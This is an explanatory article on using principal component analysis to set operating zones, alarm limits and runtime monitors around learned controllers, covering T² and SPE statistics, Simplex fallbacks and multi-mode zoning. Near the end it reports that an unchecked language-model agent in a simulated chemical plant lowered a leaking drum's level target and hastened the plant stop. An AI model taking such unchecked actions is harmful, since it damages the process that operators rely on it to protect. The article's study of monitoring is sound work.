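# Using principal component analysis to define safety bounds and operating zones around a learned controller

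## What is a learned controller, and why draw operating zones around it?

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that acquired its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by an engineer. Researchers have used such programs to balance pendulums, steer rovers and run electricity networks. These programs can outperform hand-written controllers, but it is hard to predict when they will stop working well. One response is to describe the machine's normal behaviour statistically, divide it into regions called operating zones, and attach a limit to each. While the machine runs, a separate program called a runtime monitor checks which zone it is in and can warn an operator, restrict the controller or replace it. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that condenses many sensor readings into a few combined quantities, is one way to draw the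 zones.

Using PCA to set operating zones around a learned controller combines older practices and is not one standard procedure. PCA monitoring comes from chemical engineering, the backup controller from control software, and the concern with unfamiliar data from machine learning. No published system seems to include all of these parts, so most of the evidence comes from work on the parts separately.

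### The control loop

Engineers call the machine or process being controlled, such as a drone or a refinery, the plant. Sensors measure the plant, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors and valves carry out the command. The plant's response changes what the sensors measure next. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes most autonomous machines in roughly these terms.

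*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small laboratory example. A motor swings a horizontal arm, a pole pivots freely at the arm's end, and the controller has to keep the pole upright. Its four inputs are the angles of the arm and the pole and the speeds at which those angles change. Every 4 milliseconds, it outputs one number that sets the motor voltage. A conventional controller multiplies the error in each input by a fixed gain and adds the results. An engineer who has the equations of motion can estimate the positions from which such a controller will recover.

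The neural network that Nesti and colleagues trained for the same job has 769 adjustable parameters. An evolutionary search found their values in a simulator, over 250 generations of 50 candidate networks each. Every training run stopped as soon as the pole leaned more than 20 degrees from the vertical or the arm drifted more than 45 degrees, so the training covered almost no states beyond those angles. The network will still return a voltage if the pole leans at 40 degrees, because a neural network is a formula that gives an output for any input. The voltage alone doesn't show that the pole is outside the range covered in training.

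Networks that classify images attach a confidence score to their answers, but the score is a poor safeguard because these networks can be very confident when they are wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists this overconfidence among the known weaknesses of deep networks. A plain controller like the one on the pendulum has no confidence score.

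A state is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data the model trained on. In one report, the National Academies list several ways this can happen: the training data may have gaps, a simulator may differ from the real machine, or situations that were rare in training may become common. They also warn that neural controllers can become unstable and crash the machine. Control theory has tools for analysing stability, but *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools assume explicit equations, whereas a trained network holds its input-output relation only implicitly.

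### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

Suppose a gust tips a drone onto its side. The drone's operating state is the set of values measured at that moment: its tilt, rotation rates, height and battery voltage. Engineers often add the controller's commands to this set, because a controller can mask a fault by compensating for it. If a motor is losing power, the drone may stay level for a while, and only the rising command to that motor reveals the problem.

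An operating zone is a region of states that the monitor treats alike. For a drone, hovering might be one zone and fast forward flight another. A safety bound is the limit attached to a zone. It is either a threshold that the drone must not cross, such as 30 degrees of tilt, or a restriction on the controller, such as no full-power commands near the ground.

Whether the tipped drone's state is unusual, whether the network's command is wrong there, and whether the drone is in danger are three separate questions, so "outside the zone" does not mean the same as "unsafe". At a height of 100 metres, a tilt of 60 degrees may be far outside anything in the training flights, yet the network may still give the right correction, and the drone has room to recover even if it does not. A drone flying level at its usual speed towards a power line has ordinary readings but is about to crash. The network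 can also have learned a bad response to a common situation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes the first two problems in terms of nested regions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system. Inside it is a smaller region that the model has learned, and inside that region are pockets where the model still errs. The paper's example is a car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. A pocket of error appears when the training settings that gave the best overall score left the model unable to recognise a particular sign.

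Dario and colleagues classify runtime monitors in a similar way. An ODD monitor checks measured conditions against written rules. An OOD monitor compares the input with the statistics of the training data, without using the network. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs of error.

They tested one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor used a hand-drawn operating zone, a cone of permitted approaches defined by six ranges: distance from the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), roll (within 10 degrees either way), pitch, yaw and the two angles of the flight path. The OOD monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges. The OMS monitor checked whether values from the network's last layer before the output fell inside boxes drawn around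 that layer's values for correct detections. The percentages below are shares of all 2,212 test images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors complement one another, catching nearly as many errors together as the sum of what each catches alone. But with all three running, the system still misses about half of the network's errors and rejects 39% of its correct answers. Dario and colleagues judge the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

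The same experiments show that the images a monitor flags as unusual can differ greatly from those the network gets wrong. When the ODD and OOD monitors worked together, for 12.7% of the images the network gave a wrong answer although the ODD monitor had accepted the approach as permitted and the OOD monitor had accepted the picture as ordinary. In a further test with mild random noise added to the images, the OOD monitor rejected 99.8% of them, including nearly all of the 68% that the network handled correctly. These figures don't measure danger to an aircraft, because the experiment scored single images and involved no flying.

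In this scheme, a PCA monitor fitted to sensor readings is an OOD monitor, which checks whether the present state resembles past ones. The same mathematics applied to a network's activations (the numerical outputs of its neurons) would give an OMS monitor, but neither monitor measures danger directly.

### A controller with a fallback

An alarm is of little use unless it triggers a response. The usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture, pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler fallback controller. A monitor watches the plant and switches between them. Phan, Grosu and colleagues credit the design to Sha and colleagues in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). Engineers certify the monitor and the fallback before use, so the plant remains under proper control even if the main controller has bugs, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical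 Systems* (2017) explains.

This approach suits neural networks because the network, the difficult component, no longer needs a proof. The fallback does not have to do the same job as the network. A delivery drone's fallback, for example, could just level the aircraft and land it without delivering anything. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the design.

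On the pendulum, the monitor works from an estimate of the states from which the fallback can still bring the pole upright. Nesti and colleagues approximate that region by an ellipsoid around the balanced position,

$$x^\top P x < 1,$$

where $x$ is the operating state and $P$ is a matrix that they choose to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while it stays within the recoverable region. The quantity on the left is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge. When it passes 1, the fallback takes over. The network gets control back only after the value has dropped below 0.1, and the wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid flipping back and forth. In one recorded trial a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the network drove it further towards instability, after which the monitor switched, the fallback steadied the pole and the network resumed.

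This zone separates safe states from dangerous ones because it is based on which states the fallback can recover from, regardless of how common they are. It also depends on having equations of motion, in this case for a machine with four state variables. For their second machine, a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, Nesti and colleagues drew a safety envelope by hand. They recommend this when equations that cover the unsafe situations are hard to write. Such equations are also hard to write for a plant with dozens of sensors, where data from normal operation are often the easiest information to get.

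Later designs vary most of the details. In the traditional version, the fallback kept control permanently once it took over, but Phan and colleagues return control to the network and retrain it on its mistakes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) checks the main controller's proposed commands as well as the state, so it has a chance to stop a bad command before it moves the machine. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) uses an optimisation program as the fallback for a learned controller of a power network, and switches to it when the controller's estimated uncertainty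 crosses a threshold. This estimate indicates whether the controller is reliable, not whether the grid is near a dangerous state.

All of these designs give up performance for safety whenever the monitor switches unnecessarily. Ullrich and colleagues point out that replacing an AI system at a threshold works across many applications but limits what the AI system can do.

### Principal component analysis

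PCA goes back about a century to the statisticians Pearson and Hotelling, according to *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data*. It replaces the original measurements with new, uncorrelated variables. The first captures as much of the variation in the data as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, say the aim is to reduce the number of dimensions and make the data easier to interpret while losing little information.

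Take $n$ recordings of a plant with $p$ sensors. The calculation, which *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022) sets out for process monitoring, runs as follows:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{s_j}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z^{(i)} z^{(i)\top}, \qquad C v_j = \lambda_j v_j, \qquad t = V_k^\top z.$$

We first subtract each sensor's average $\mu_j$ from its reading $x_j$ and divide by its standard deviation $s_j$, so that degrees and volts become comparable. The covariance matrix $C$ of the scaled recordings contains the correlation between every pair of sensors. Its eigenvectors $v_j$ are the principal components, which are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the data along its direction. The columns of $V_k$ are the $k$ components with the largest eigenvalues, in descending order, and they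 span the retained subspace. Multiplying a new scaled reading by $V_k^\top$ projects it onto these components and gives its scores $t$, the coordinates along each one.

If a drone's motor current and rotor speed have a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, and the direction in which both readings rise together carries 95% of the variance. Suppose the propeller jams, so that current rises to two standard deviations above its average and speed falls to two below. An alarm set at three standard deviations on each sensor would not go off. But the combined reading lies 2.8 standardized units from the line along which the two normally move, where the typical scatter is about 0.3. A PCA monitor that keeps only the first component would give this reading a score of zero and a very large distance from the retained subspace. In practice, monitors track departures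 within the subspace with a statistic called T² and distance from it with one called SPE, and raise an alarm when either exceeds its control limit.

Sensors on one machine are correlated because the same physics drives them. Engineers like PCA mainly because it turns these correlations into a boundary that limits on single sensors cannot express. The result is also easy to interpret, since each component is a weighted list of sensors and an engineer can look up which of them pushed a reading out of range.

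The number of components needed to capture most of the variance depends on the machine. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes*, a biological study, reports that two components quite often hold over 95% of the variance. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a simulated chemical plant with 42 signals needed 23 components to reach 95.6%. Scaling is one likely reason. A temperature that a controller holds nearly constant contributes mostly noise, and scaling gives that noise the same weight as real movement in other signals.

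*OperAItor* describes the published system most similar to the whole scheme. Its PCA model learned normal operation from 3,040 simulated samples of 34 process measurements and the outputs of eight conventional controllers. When either monitoring statistic stays above its limit for three samples in a row, the software confirms a fault and calls a large language model, which proposes operator actions such as starting a spare pump. Two of the five configurations that Vyas and Mercangöz compare also define normal, upset and emergency modes for the plant, and the language model's permissions depend on the mode. A confirmed PCA fault puts the plant in upset mode.

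PCA does help decide what the learned component in *OperAItor* may do, which is the core of the idea, but there are large differences. *OperAItor* uses one statistical boundary instead of several zones, its language model supervises conventional controllers instead of driving the valves itself, and all of its tests were in simulation. Its alarm also brings the learned component in, whereas a Simplex monitor would take it out.

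## How does principal component analysis turn normal operating data into a boundary?

An engineer builds a PCA boundary from recordings of a machine working normally. The engineer standardises the recordings, finds the principal components, and keeps the first $k$. The next step is to measure how far normal points lie from the centre of the data and from the subspace those components span, and to set a limit on each distance. These two limits define the boundary. While the machine runs, the monitor standardises each new sample with the recordings' averages and standard deviations, computes the same two distances, and raises an alarm if either exceeds its limit. The procedure needs no examples of faults, which is useful for machines that rarely fail.

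### Choosing the data and the components

The recordings have to cover the full range of normal behaviour, because the monitor will treat anything missing from them as abnormal. Qin (2019), in *Latent Variable Analytics and Nonlinear and Dynamic Extensions*, lists good coverage as the first requirement, followed by the treatment of missing values and outliers. Bad samples inflate the variances, which widens the boundary and lets later faults go undetected. In a demonstration using measurements at three sites on semiconductor wafers, Qin first builds a model from every wafer, then removes the bad ones and recalculates the limits from the normal wafers.

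Some correlations in the recordings come from the controller, not from the physics of the plant. In a boiler, for example, the controller may hold air flow and fuel flow in a fixed ratio, so the two rise and fall together, but they might not under a different controller. A PCA model therefore describes a plant together with the controller that was running it. If engineers retrain a neural controller, the old boundary may no longer fit, even though the plant is the same.

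Choosing how many components to keep is partly a matter of judgement, and Qin writes that the question has "no simple answer". One common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Qin uses 90%, while Centofanti (2025), in *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis*, reports a usual range of 70 to 90%. Another rule is to plot the eigenvalues in descending order and look for the elbow where the curve flattens.

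Two components are enough for Qin's boiler data, which cover four variables: fuel flow, steam flow, air pressure at the burners and oxygen left in the exhaust. The first component gives the first three variables weights of about 0.58 each and oxygen only 0.06, so it roughly measures how hard the boiler is working. The second has a weight of 0.996 on oxygen and almost nothing on the rest, so it mainly measures exhaust oxygen.

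Whatever the choice of $k$, directions left out of the retained subspace are still monitored, because movement along them counts towards the distance from that subspace. If $k$ is too small, ordinary movements of the plant add to this distance and raise its limit, so small faults go undetected. If $k$ is too large, the retained subspace includes directions that contain only noise.

### Two distances and the shape they make

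The two monitoring statistics are

$$T^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = \lVert z - V_k t \rVert^2 .$$

$z$ is the standardised sample, $t_i$ is its score on component $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of normal data along that component. $V_k t$ is the point in the retained subspace closest to $z$.

T² is the sum of the squared scores, each divided by the variance of normal data in its direction, so a deviation of a given size counts for less in directions where normal data vary more. Points with the same T² form an ellipsoid, stretched along the directions of greatest variation. SPE is the squared distance between the sample and the subspace. With three sensors and two components kept, the permitted region is shaped like an elliptical plate. The limit on T² sets how far the plate extends, and the limit on SPE sets its thickness.

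SPE doesn't divide by variances. Qin explains that the variances outside the retained subspace are tiny, and some are close to zero, so dividing by them would make the statistic extremely sensitive to small errors in estimating them.

A small example makes the calculation concrete. Take the drone's motor current and rotor speed again, with their correlation of 0.9 and eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, and keep only the first component. For readings $z_1$ and $z_2$ the score is $t = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the statistics become

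$$T^2 = \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{3.8}, \qquad \mathrm{SPE} = \frac{(z_1-z_2)^2}{2}.$$

If the readings are Gaussian, T² here follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so 99% of normal samples have a T² below 6.63. The discarded direction has a variance of 0.1, so the 99% limit for SPE is 0.1 × 6.63, or about 0.66.

| Reading (current, speed) | T² (limit 6.63) | SPE (limit 0.66) | Result |
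| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 4.21 | 0 | Passes |
| (3, 3) | 9.47 | 0 | T² alarm |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 4.5 | SPE alarm |

At (3, 3) the two sensor readings still match, but the motor is working much harder than usual. The reading (1.5, −1.5) resembles the jammed propeller, since each sensor alone looks normal but current is up while speed is down. T² is zero at this point, so a monitor using only T² would place it at the centre of normal operation. If the monitor used only SPE, it would accept both (3, 3) and (30, 30).

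In this example the permitted region is a strip along the diagonal, about 7.1 units long and 1.6 wide. It covers roughly a third of the area that separate limits of three standard deviations on each sensor would allow. Keeping both components would turn the strip into an ellipse. SPE would then always be zero, leaving T², with a new limit of 9.21, as the only test. T² would still flag (1.5, −1.5), with a value of 45, because the small eigenvalue now appears in the denominator. This would be fine with two sensors and plenty of data, but with forty sensors some eigenvalues would be too small to estimate reliably.

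Engineers run the two charts side by side. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes them as complementary because T² covers variation already in the model and SPE covers new variation. Liu and Liu (2019), in *Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC*, say that SPE usually detects the fault, while T² mostly follows normal changes in the data. This makes sense for the faulty temperature sensors they study, because a faulty sensor's readings lose their usual relation to the others. SPE may be less reliable for a learned controller, which could push a healthy machine to an extreme where the sensor readings still keep their usual relations.

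### Where to set the limits

A control limit sets the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal samples that exceed the limit. With a 1% limit, a monitor that samples every 30 seconds would raise about 29 false alarms per chart in a day's 2,880 samples. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) samples every 10 seconds to detect attacks on industrial systems and accepts about one false alarm every three hours, or roughly 0.1% of samples. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms tire operators and erode their trust in the system.

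Some monitors add a lower limit that triggers only a warning. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* sets this limit at 95%. For the drone's T², this limit is 3.84, so the reading (2, 2) would produce a warning but no alarm.

Running several charts multiplies the false alarms. If T² and SPE each have a 1% rate, nearly 2% of normal samples will trip at least one of them. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, gives each chart half of the total, which raises the drone's limits to 7.88 and 0.79. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems Using End-of-Line Testing* (2026), a case study at Ford, monitors five phases of a gearbox test with one T² chart each, using a nonlinear variant of PCA. To keep the overall rate at 0.27%, the conventional figure for limits at three standard deviations, it sets each chart to

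$$1 - (1 - 0.0027)^{1/5} \approx 0.00054.$$

The oldest way to place a limit is a formula that assumes Gaussian data. The chi-square value of 6.63 would be exact if the engineer knew the true averages and variances. With estimates from $n$ normal samples, the limit for new samples has to be somewhat higher:

$$T^2_{\lim} = \frac{k(n^2-1)}{n(n-k)}\,F_{k,\,n-k;\,\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $F$ is the value that an F-distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For the drone this gives 8.59 with 20 samples and 6.97 with 100, and approaches 6.63 as $n$ grows. The samples used to fit the model need a different formula, because they helped to determine the averages and variances against which they are judged. JMP's *Limits* (2021), part of the manual for a statistics program, uses a beta distribution for those and the F distribution for new data.

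SPE is a sum of squares with unequal variances, so its distribution has no equally simple form. Qin approximates it by a scaled chi-square distribution, with limit $g\,\chi^2_{h;\alpha}$, where

$$g = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_1}, \qquad h = \frac{\theta_1^2}{\theta_2}, \qquad \theta_m = \sum_{j>k} \lambda_j^m .$$

The sums run over the eigenvalues of the components left out. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* (2022) uses a formula by Jackson and Mudholkar from 1979:

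$$\mathrm{SPE}_{\lim} = \theta_1\left[1 + \frac{c\,\sqrt{2\theta_2 h_0^2}}{\theta_1} + \frac{\theta_2 h_0 (h_0-1)}{\theta_1^2}\right]^{1/h_0}, \qquad h_0 = 1 - \frac{2\theta_1\theta_3}{3\theta_2^2},$$

with $c = 2.33$ for a 99% limit. With only the eigenvalue 0.1 left out, Qin's approximation gives 0.663 and the older formula 0.659, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

The Gaussian assumption matters more. It is justified by the central limit theorem, since each score is a weighted sum of many readings and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution. *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* relies on this argument. But the argument weakens when the readings all move together, as they do on most machines, and it fails if the plant switches between distinct ways of running. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) notes that skewed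 data and data with several peaks are common in industry, and that limits which ignore this can cause false alarms or miss real changes. Qin recalls that when engineers at the computer maker DEC brought textbook control charts to chip manufacturing in the mid-1980s, far too many points fell outside the limits because batch production did not fit the textbook methods.

In the chemical-plant study by Vyas and Mercangöz, the theoretical 99% limit for T² was 42.1, but the actual 99th percentile in their normal data was 67.9, about 60% higher. The theoretical limit would therefore have flagged more than 1% of normal samples. For SPE the two figures were much closer, at 4.78 and 5.07. Their normal data included random disturbances and steady operation at 70% and 85% of full throughput as well as the standard setting, and a single ellipsoid has to cover all of these conditions. Separate zones are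 the obvious alternative. Vyas and Mercangöz use the larger of the two limits for each statistic, which is a sensible precaution against false alarms but makes faults more likely to go unnoticed.

Kernel density estimation sets the limit without the Gaussian formula. It places a small smooth bump on every value of T² or SPE seen in normal operation, adds the bumps into a curve, and puts the limit where 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left. The curve can take any shape, but the limit is in the far tail, where the curve depends on few samples and on how wide the engineer makes the bumps.

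An even simpler method is to take the limit from a percentile of the observed values. *funcharts* (2022), which describes an R package, does this for both charts and splits the false alarms equally between them. Centofanti also fits the PCA model on one part of the normal data and takes the percentiles from another. The components were chosen to lie close to the fitting data, so SPE is lower on those samples than on new ones, and a limit taken from them would be too tight.

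Centofanti's example is a passenger and vehicle ferry. The variables are carbon dioxide emissions per nautical mile, speed, and the wind along and across the ship, each recorded as a curve over the voyage. Of 144 normal voyages, 104 were used to fit the model and 40 to set the limits. The charts then flagged several of 50 further voyages. Forty voyages are few for setting a limit, because a percentile far out in the tail depends on the one or two most extreme voyages. Another set of 40 could have given a noticeably different limit.

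Conformal calibration makes this dependence on sample size explicit. Burger describes the steps. An engineer chooses a score that is higher for stranger samples, computes it for $n$ normal samples kept out of the fitting, and sorts the results. The limit is the score in position

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. With 99 samples and a 1% false alarm rate, this is the largest score. With fewer than 99, the position does not exist, and no finite limit can guarantee 1%. The conventional rate of 0.27% needs at least 370 samples, and the Ford study's rate of 0.054% would need more than 1,800.

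In return, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ whatever the distribution of the data, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* stresses that this guarantee hardly depends on how the scores are computed. T² and SPE can both serve as scores. Burger also converts each new score into a p-value, roughly the share of calibration samples with scores at least as high, and plots it on a chart with a single limit at $\alpha$. In his simulations, a conformal chart caught more points after a shift than a conventional chart did, even with Gaussian data. The Gaussian result is surprising because the two limits should nearly coincide for such data, and it may be due to chance.

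The guarantee requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Control data often break this condition because readings taken half a minute apart resemble each other, machines wear, and seasons change. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) identifies exchangeability as the obstacle in its own setting, and cites a proof that the method still works on many kinds of dependent data with a somewhat weaker guarantee. The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal operation, so a monitor can stay within 1% overall and still give constant false alarms in one rare but normal condition. The guarantee does not limit how many faults the monitor will miss.

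For a plant with thousands of normal samples, percentiles from held-out data seem the better default, and adding the conformal correction takes almost no extra work. The formulas remain useful when data are scarce, because there are then too few samples to estimate the tail without the Gaussian assumption.

### A single index, and which sensors to blame

Two charts can disagree, so some engineers merge them. Liu and Liu use an index that they credit to Yue and Qin:

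$$\varphi = \frac{T^2}{T^2_{\lim}} + \frac{\mathrm{SPE}}{\mathrm{SPE}_{\lim}} .$$

The limit for $\varphi$ is above 1 because a normal sample can be moderately high on both measures. For the drone's two sensors with Gaussian data, the 99% limit is 1.39. Liu and Liu's three models of an air-conditioning system have limits between 1.36 and 1.41.

The readings in the table score 0.63, 1.43 and 6.78, so the results stay the same, though (3, 3) now fails only narrowly. Near the edges, the index and the separate charts can give different results. The reading (2.9, 1.9) passes both charts, with T² at 6.06 and SPE at 0.50, but fails the index at 1.67. The reading (2.6, 2.6) fails the T² chart at 7.12 but passes the index at 1.07. Merging the charts replaces the strip with an ellipse, cutting off its corners and extending its ends. This isn't obviously an improvement for a safety monitor, because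 it permits larger excursions as long as the sensors agree.

An alarm is more useful if it names the sensors involved. Burger complains that a T² value does not do this, which is true of the number on its own, and equally true of his p-value. Contribution plots fill the gap by splitting each statistic into one term per sensor:

$$c_i^{\mathrm{SPE}} = (z_i - \hat z_i)^2, \qquad c_i^{T^2} = z_i\,\big(V_k \Lambda_k^{-1} V_k^\top z\big)_i ,$$

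where $\hat z = V_k t$ is the reconstructed sample and $\Lambda_k$ the diagonal matrix of the retained eigenvalues. The terms add up to the statistic, and the operator looks for the tallest bars. On Centofanti's ferry, one voyage exceeded the T² limit, and the plot pointed to an unusual crosswind. On another, which exceeded both limits, all the variables contributed.

The T² and SPE plots can also highlight different sensors for the same fault. In *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* (2026), which uses a nonlinear form of PCA, three variables drove the T² alarm 80 minutes after a fault began, and one of them also stood out in SPE.

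The bars can mislead because, as Qin warns, contributions "smear" a fault from one sensor onto others. Suppose the drone is running exactly at its average and the current sensor reads 2 too high. The sample is (2, 0), its reconstruction is (1, 1), and each sensor contributes 1 to an SPE of 2, even though the rotor sensor is working perfectly. More sensors reduce the smearing. With four equally correlated sensors and one component, the faulty one contributes nine times as much as each of the others.

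Oddly, T² contributions can also be negative. For the reading (3, −1), they are 1.58 and −0.53. Qin says the T² contribution is hard to define and mentions an alternative based on reconstructing the faulty reading. Vyas and Mercangöz set negative terms to zero, divide each contribution by the limit of its statistic, and rank the sensors by the total.

### A test on a simulated chemical plant

Vyas and Mercangöz use all of these parts together on a plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The monitor reads the plant's 42 signals every half minute, so its 3,040 normal samples cover about 25 hours of operation. To suppress false alarms, it raises an alarm only when three samples in a row exceed a limit. Because the samples are not independent, this rule reduces false alarms by less than the drop from 1% per sample to one in a million for three in a row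 that independence would give. The rule also delays every detection by at least a minute.

The study reports detection times for four faults. The last column of the table below comes from separate runs of the same plant, in which the fault continued without intervention until an automatic safety interlock stopped production.

| Fault | PCA confirms within | Plant stops after |
| --- | --- | --- |
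| Reflux pump fails | 2.0 min | 6.9 min |
| Condenser loses cooling | 1.5 min | 13.2 min |
| Reactor pressure sensor is biased | 1.0 min | 187.5 min |
| Hydrogen vent valve gradually degrades | 8.5 min | 167.8 min |

The monitor detected the fault early enough to act in all four cases, though the failure of the reflux pump, which returns condensed liquid to the column, left less than five minutes. The valve fault took longest to detect because the valve's capacity fell gradually, and the statistics changed only after the pressure had drifted. Neither statistic crossed its limit before the faults began, but each test included only 15 minutes of normal running, too little to measure the false alarm rate.

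The pressure sensor fault first appeared mainly in SPE, because the biased reading no longer matched the other sensors. The controller then acted on the wrong pressure and changed the plant's operating conditions, and a larger T² response developed at around 47 minutes, about half an hour after the fault. For the reflux pump, one of the largest contributions came from a controller's output rather than a process measurement, which supports the decision to monitor commands as well.

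In one of the study's two protocols, only a PCA confirmation could call the AI agent, not a pump-failure signal or an ordinary process alarm. In the other, the agent also responded to ordinary alarms. The monitor confirmed a fault in all 20 test scenarios, some of which had several faults at once. A fixed set of rules, using the contributions, alarms and pump states, ranked a true fault first in 14 scenarios, compared with 15 for the language model GPT-5 nano and 18 for GPT-5 mini. All three had a true fault among their top three guesses every time. Most mistakes involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor.

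Without the agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With GPT-5 nano acting on PCA confirmations, the number fell to nine when its proposals went unchecked, and to five when they were first tested in a simulation of the plant. In that simulation, a PCA-confirmed fault counted as resolved only once both statistics were back below their limits, and the sum of the two ratios in $\varphi$ was the last criterion for ranking imperfect actions. The simulation was an exact copy of the plant, which no real operator would have, and each scenario ran only once. The plant was also paused while the agent decided. A checked decision took 167 seconds on average, more than half of the 4.9 minutes between the confirmed alarm and the plant stop in the reflux pump case.

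A correct alarm did not always lead to a good response. In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the target for the drum's liquid level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, but would have run until about 46 minutes with no agent.

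## How can the operating state be divided into several zones?

A drone that takes off, cruises and lands produces three separate clusters of normal readings. A single PCA boundary around all three also encloses the gaps between them, so the monitor accepts states that the drone has never been in.

For example, suppose a machine spends half its time in each of two modes, and a reading averages −5 in one and +5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The pooled data have an average of 0 and a variance of 26, so $T^2 = x^2/26$. With the Gaussian 99% limit of 6.63, the monitor accepts everything from −13.1 to 13.1. A reading of 0 practically never occurs, yet its T² is zero, the lowest possible value. A reading of 10 also passes, although it is five standard deviations above the upper mode. At the same limit, separate zones around the two modes would have a total width of 10.3 instead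 of 26.3.

Fitting the model to one mode causes the opposite problem, because every legitimate change of mode looks like a fault. In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026), a PCA monitor fitted to normal running reacted most strongly to a shutdown and the start-up after it, and only weakly to subtle instabilities. In *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (2026), many detectors raised the same false alarms at a nuclear plant, and two of these coincided with scheduled reactor shutdowns.

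*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) compares one pooled model with a separate model for each mode of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that makes two liquids in a ratio of 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90, depending on the mode. The models are autoencoders, neural networks that compress the plant's 52 variables and then reconstruct them, and the reconstruction error is used in place of SPE. On 28 ordinary faults, separate models modestly raised the average F1 score (which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct) from 0.46 to 0.53.

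The difference was much larger when Islam and Carden switched the plant to another mode without telling the monitor. The separate models flagged every switch, while the pooled model flagged only two of nine runs for the worst pair of modes. The abstract reports this as a failure in 77.8% of scenarios, but that figure covers only that pair. The pooled model had learned both modes as normal and had no information about which was intended, so it had little basis for flagging a switch. The experiment supports telling a monitor the intended mode more than it supports tightening the boundaries.

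### Finding zones with principal component decomposition

If nobody has labelled the modes, an algorithm has to find them in the data. *Assured Autonomy Using Dynamic Monitors and Simulation (ADAM DMS)* (Robertson and Manghwani, 2022), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes one called principal component decomposition. It cuts a cloud of points into pieces along its principal components, then rejoins pieces that belong together.

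The clustering method was developed for a simulated quadcopter that had to learn to recover from dangerous positions. Such a learning program usually needs a table with an entry for every cell of a grid over the state space, and the table soon becomes enormous. The method replaces the grid with clusters, using many small ones where the outcome of an action changes quickly and few elsewhere. The project's runtime monitor is a separate neural network trained on simulated crashes, so the clusters do not set its safety bound.

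Robertson and Manghwani had tried standard clustering methods such as K-means, but these require the user to choose the number of clusters. Their algorithm chooses it by description length, the number of bits needed to write down all the data. The best possible code spends $\log_2(1/p)$ bits on an outcome of probability $p$, as *Data Compression Explained* sets out, so a model that predicts the points well gives a short description. The total to minimise is

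$$L = \sum_i \Big[ D(C_i) + \sum_{d \in C_i} \big( -\log_2 P(d \mid C_i) - \log_2 P(d \in C_i) \big) \Big].$$

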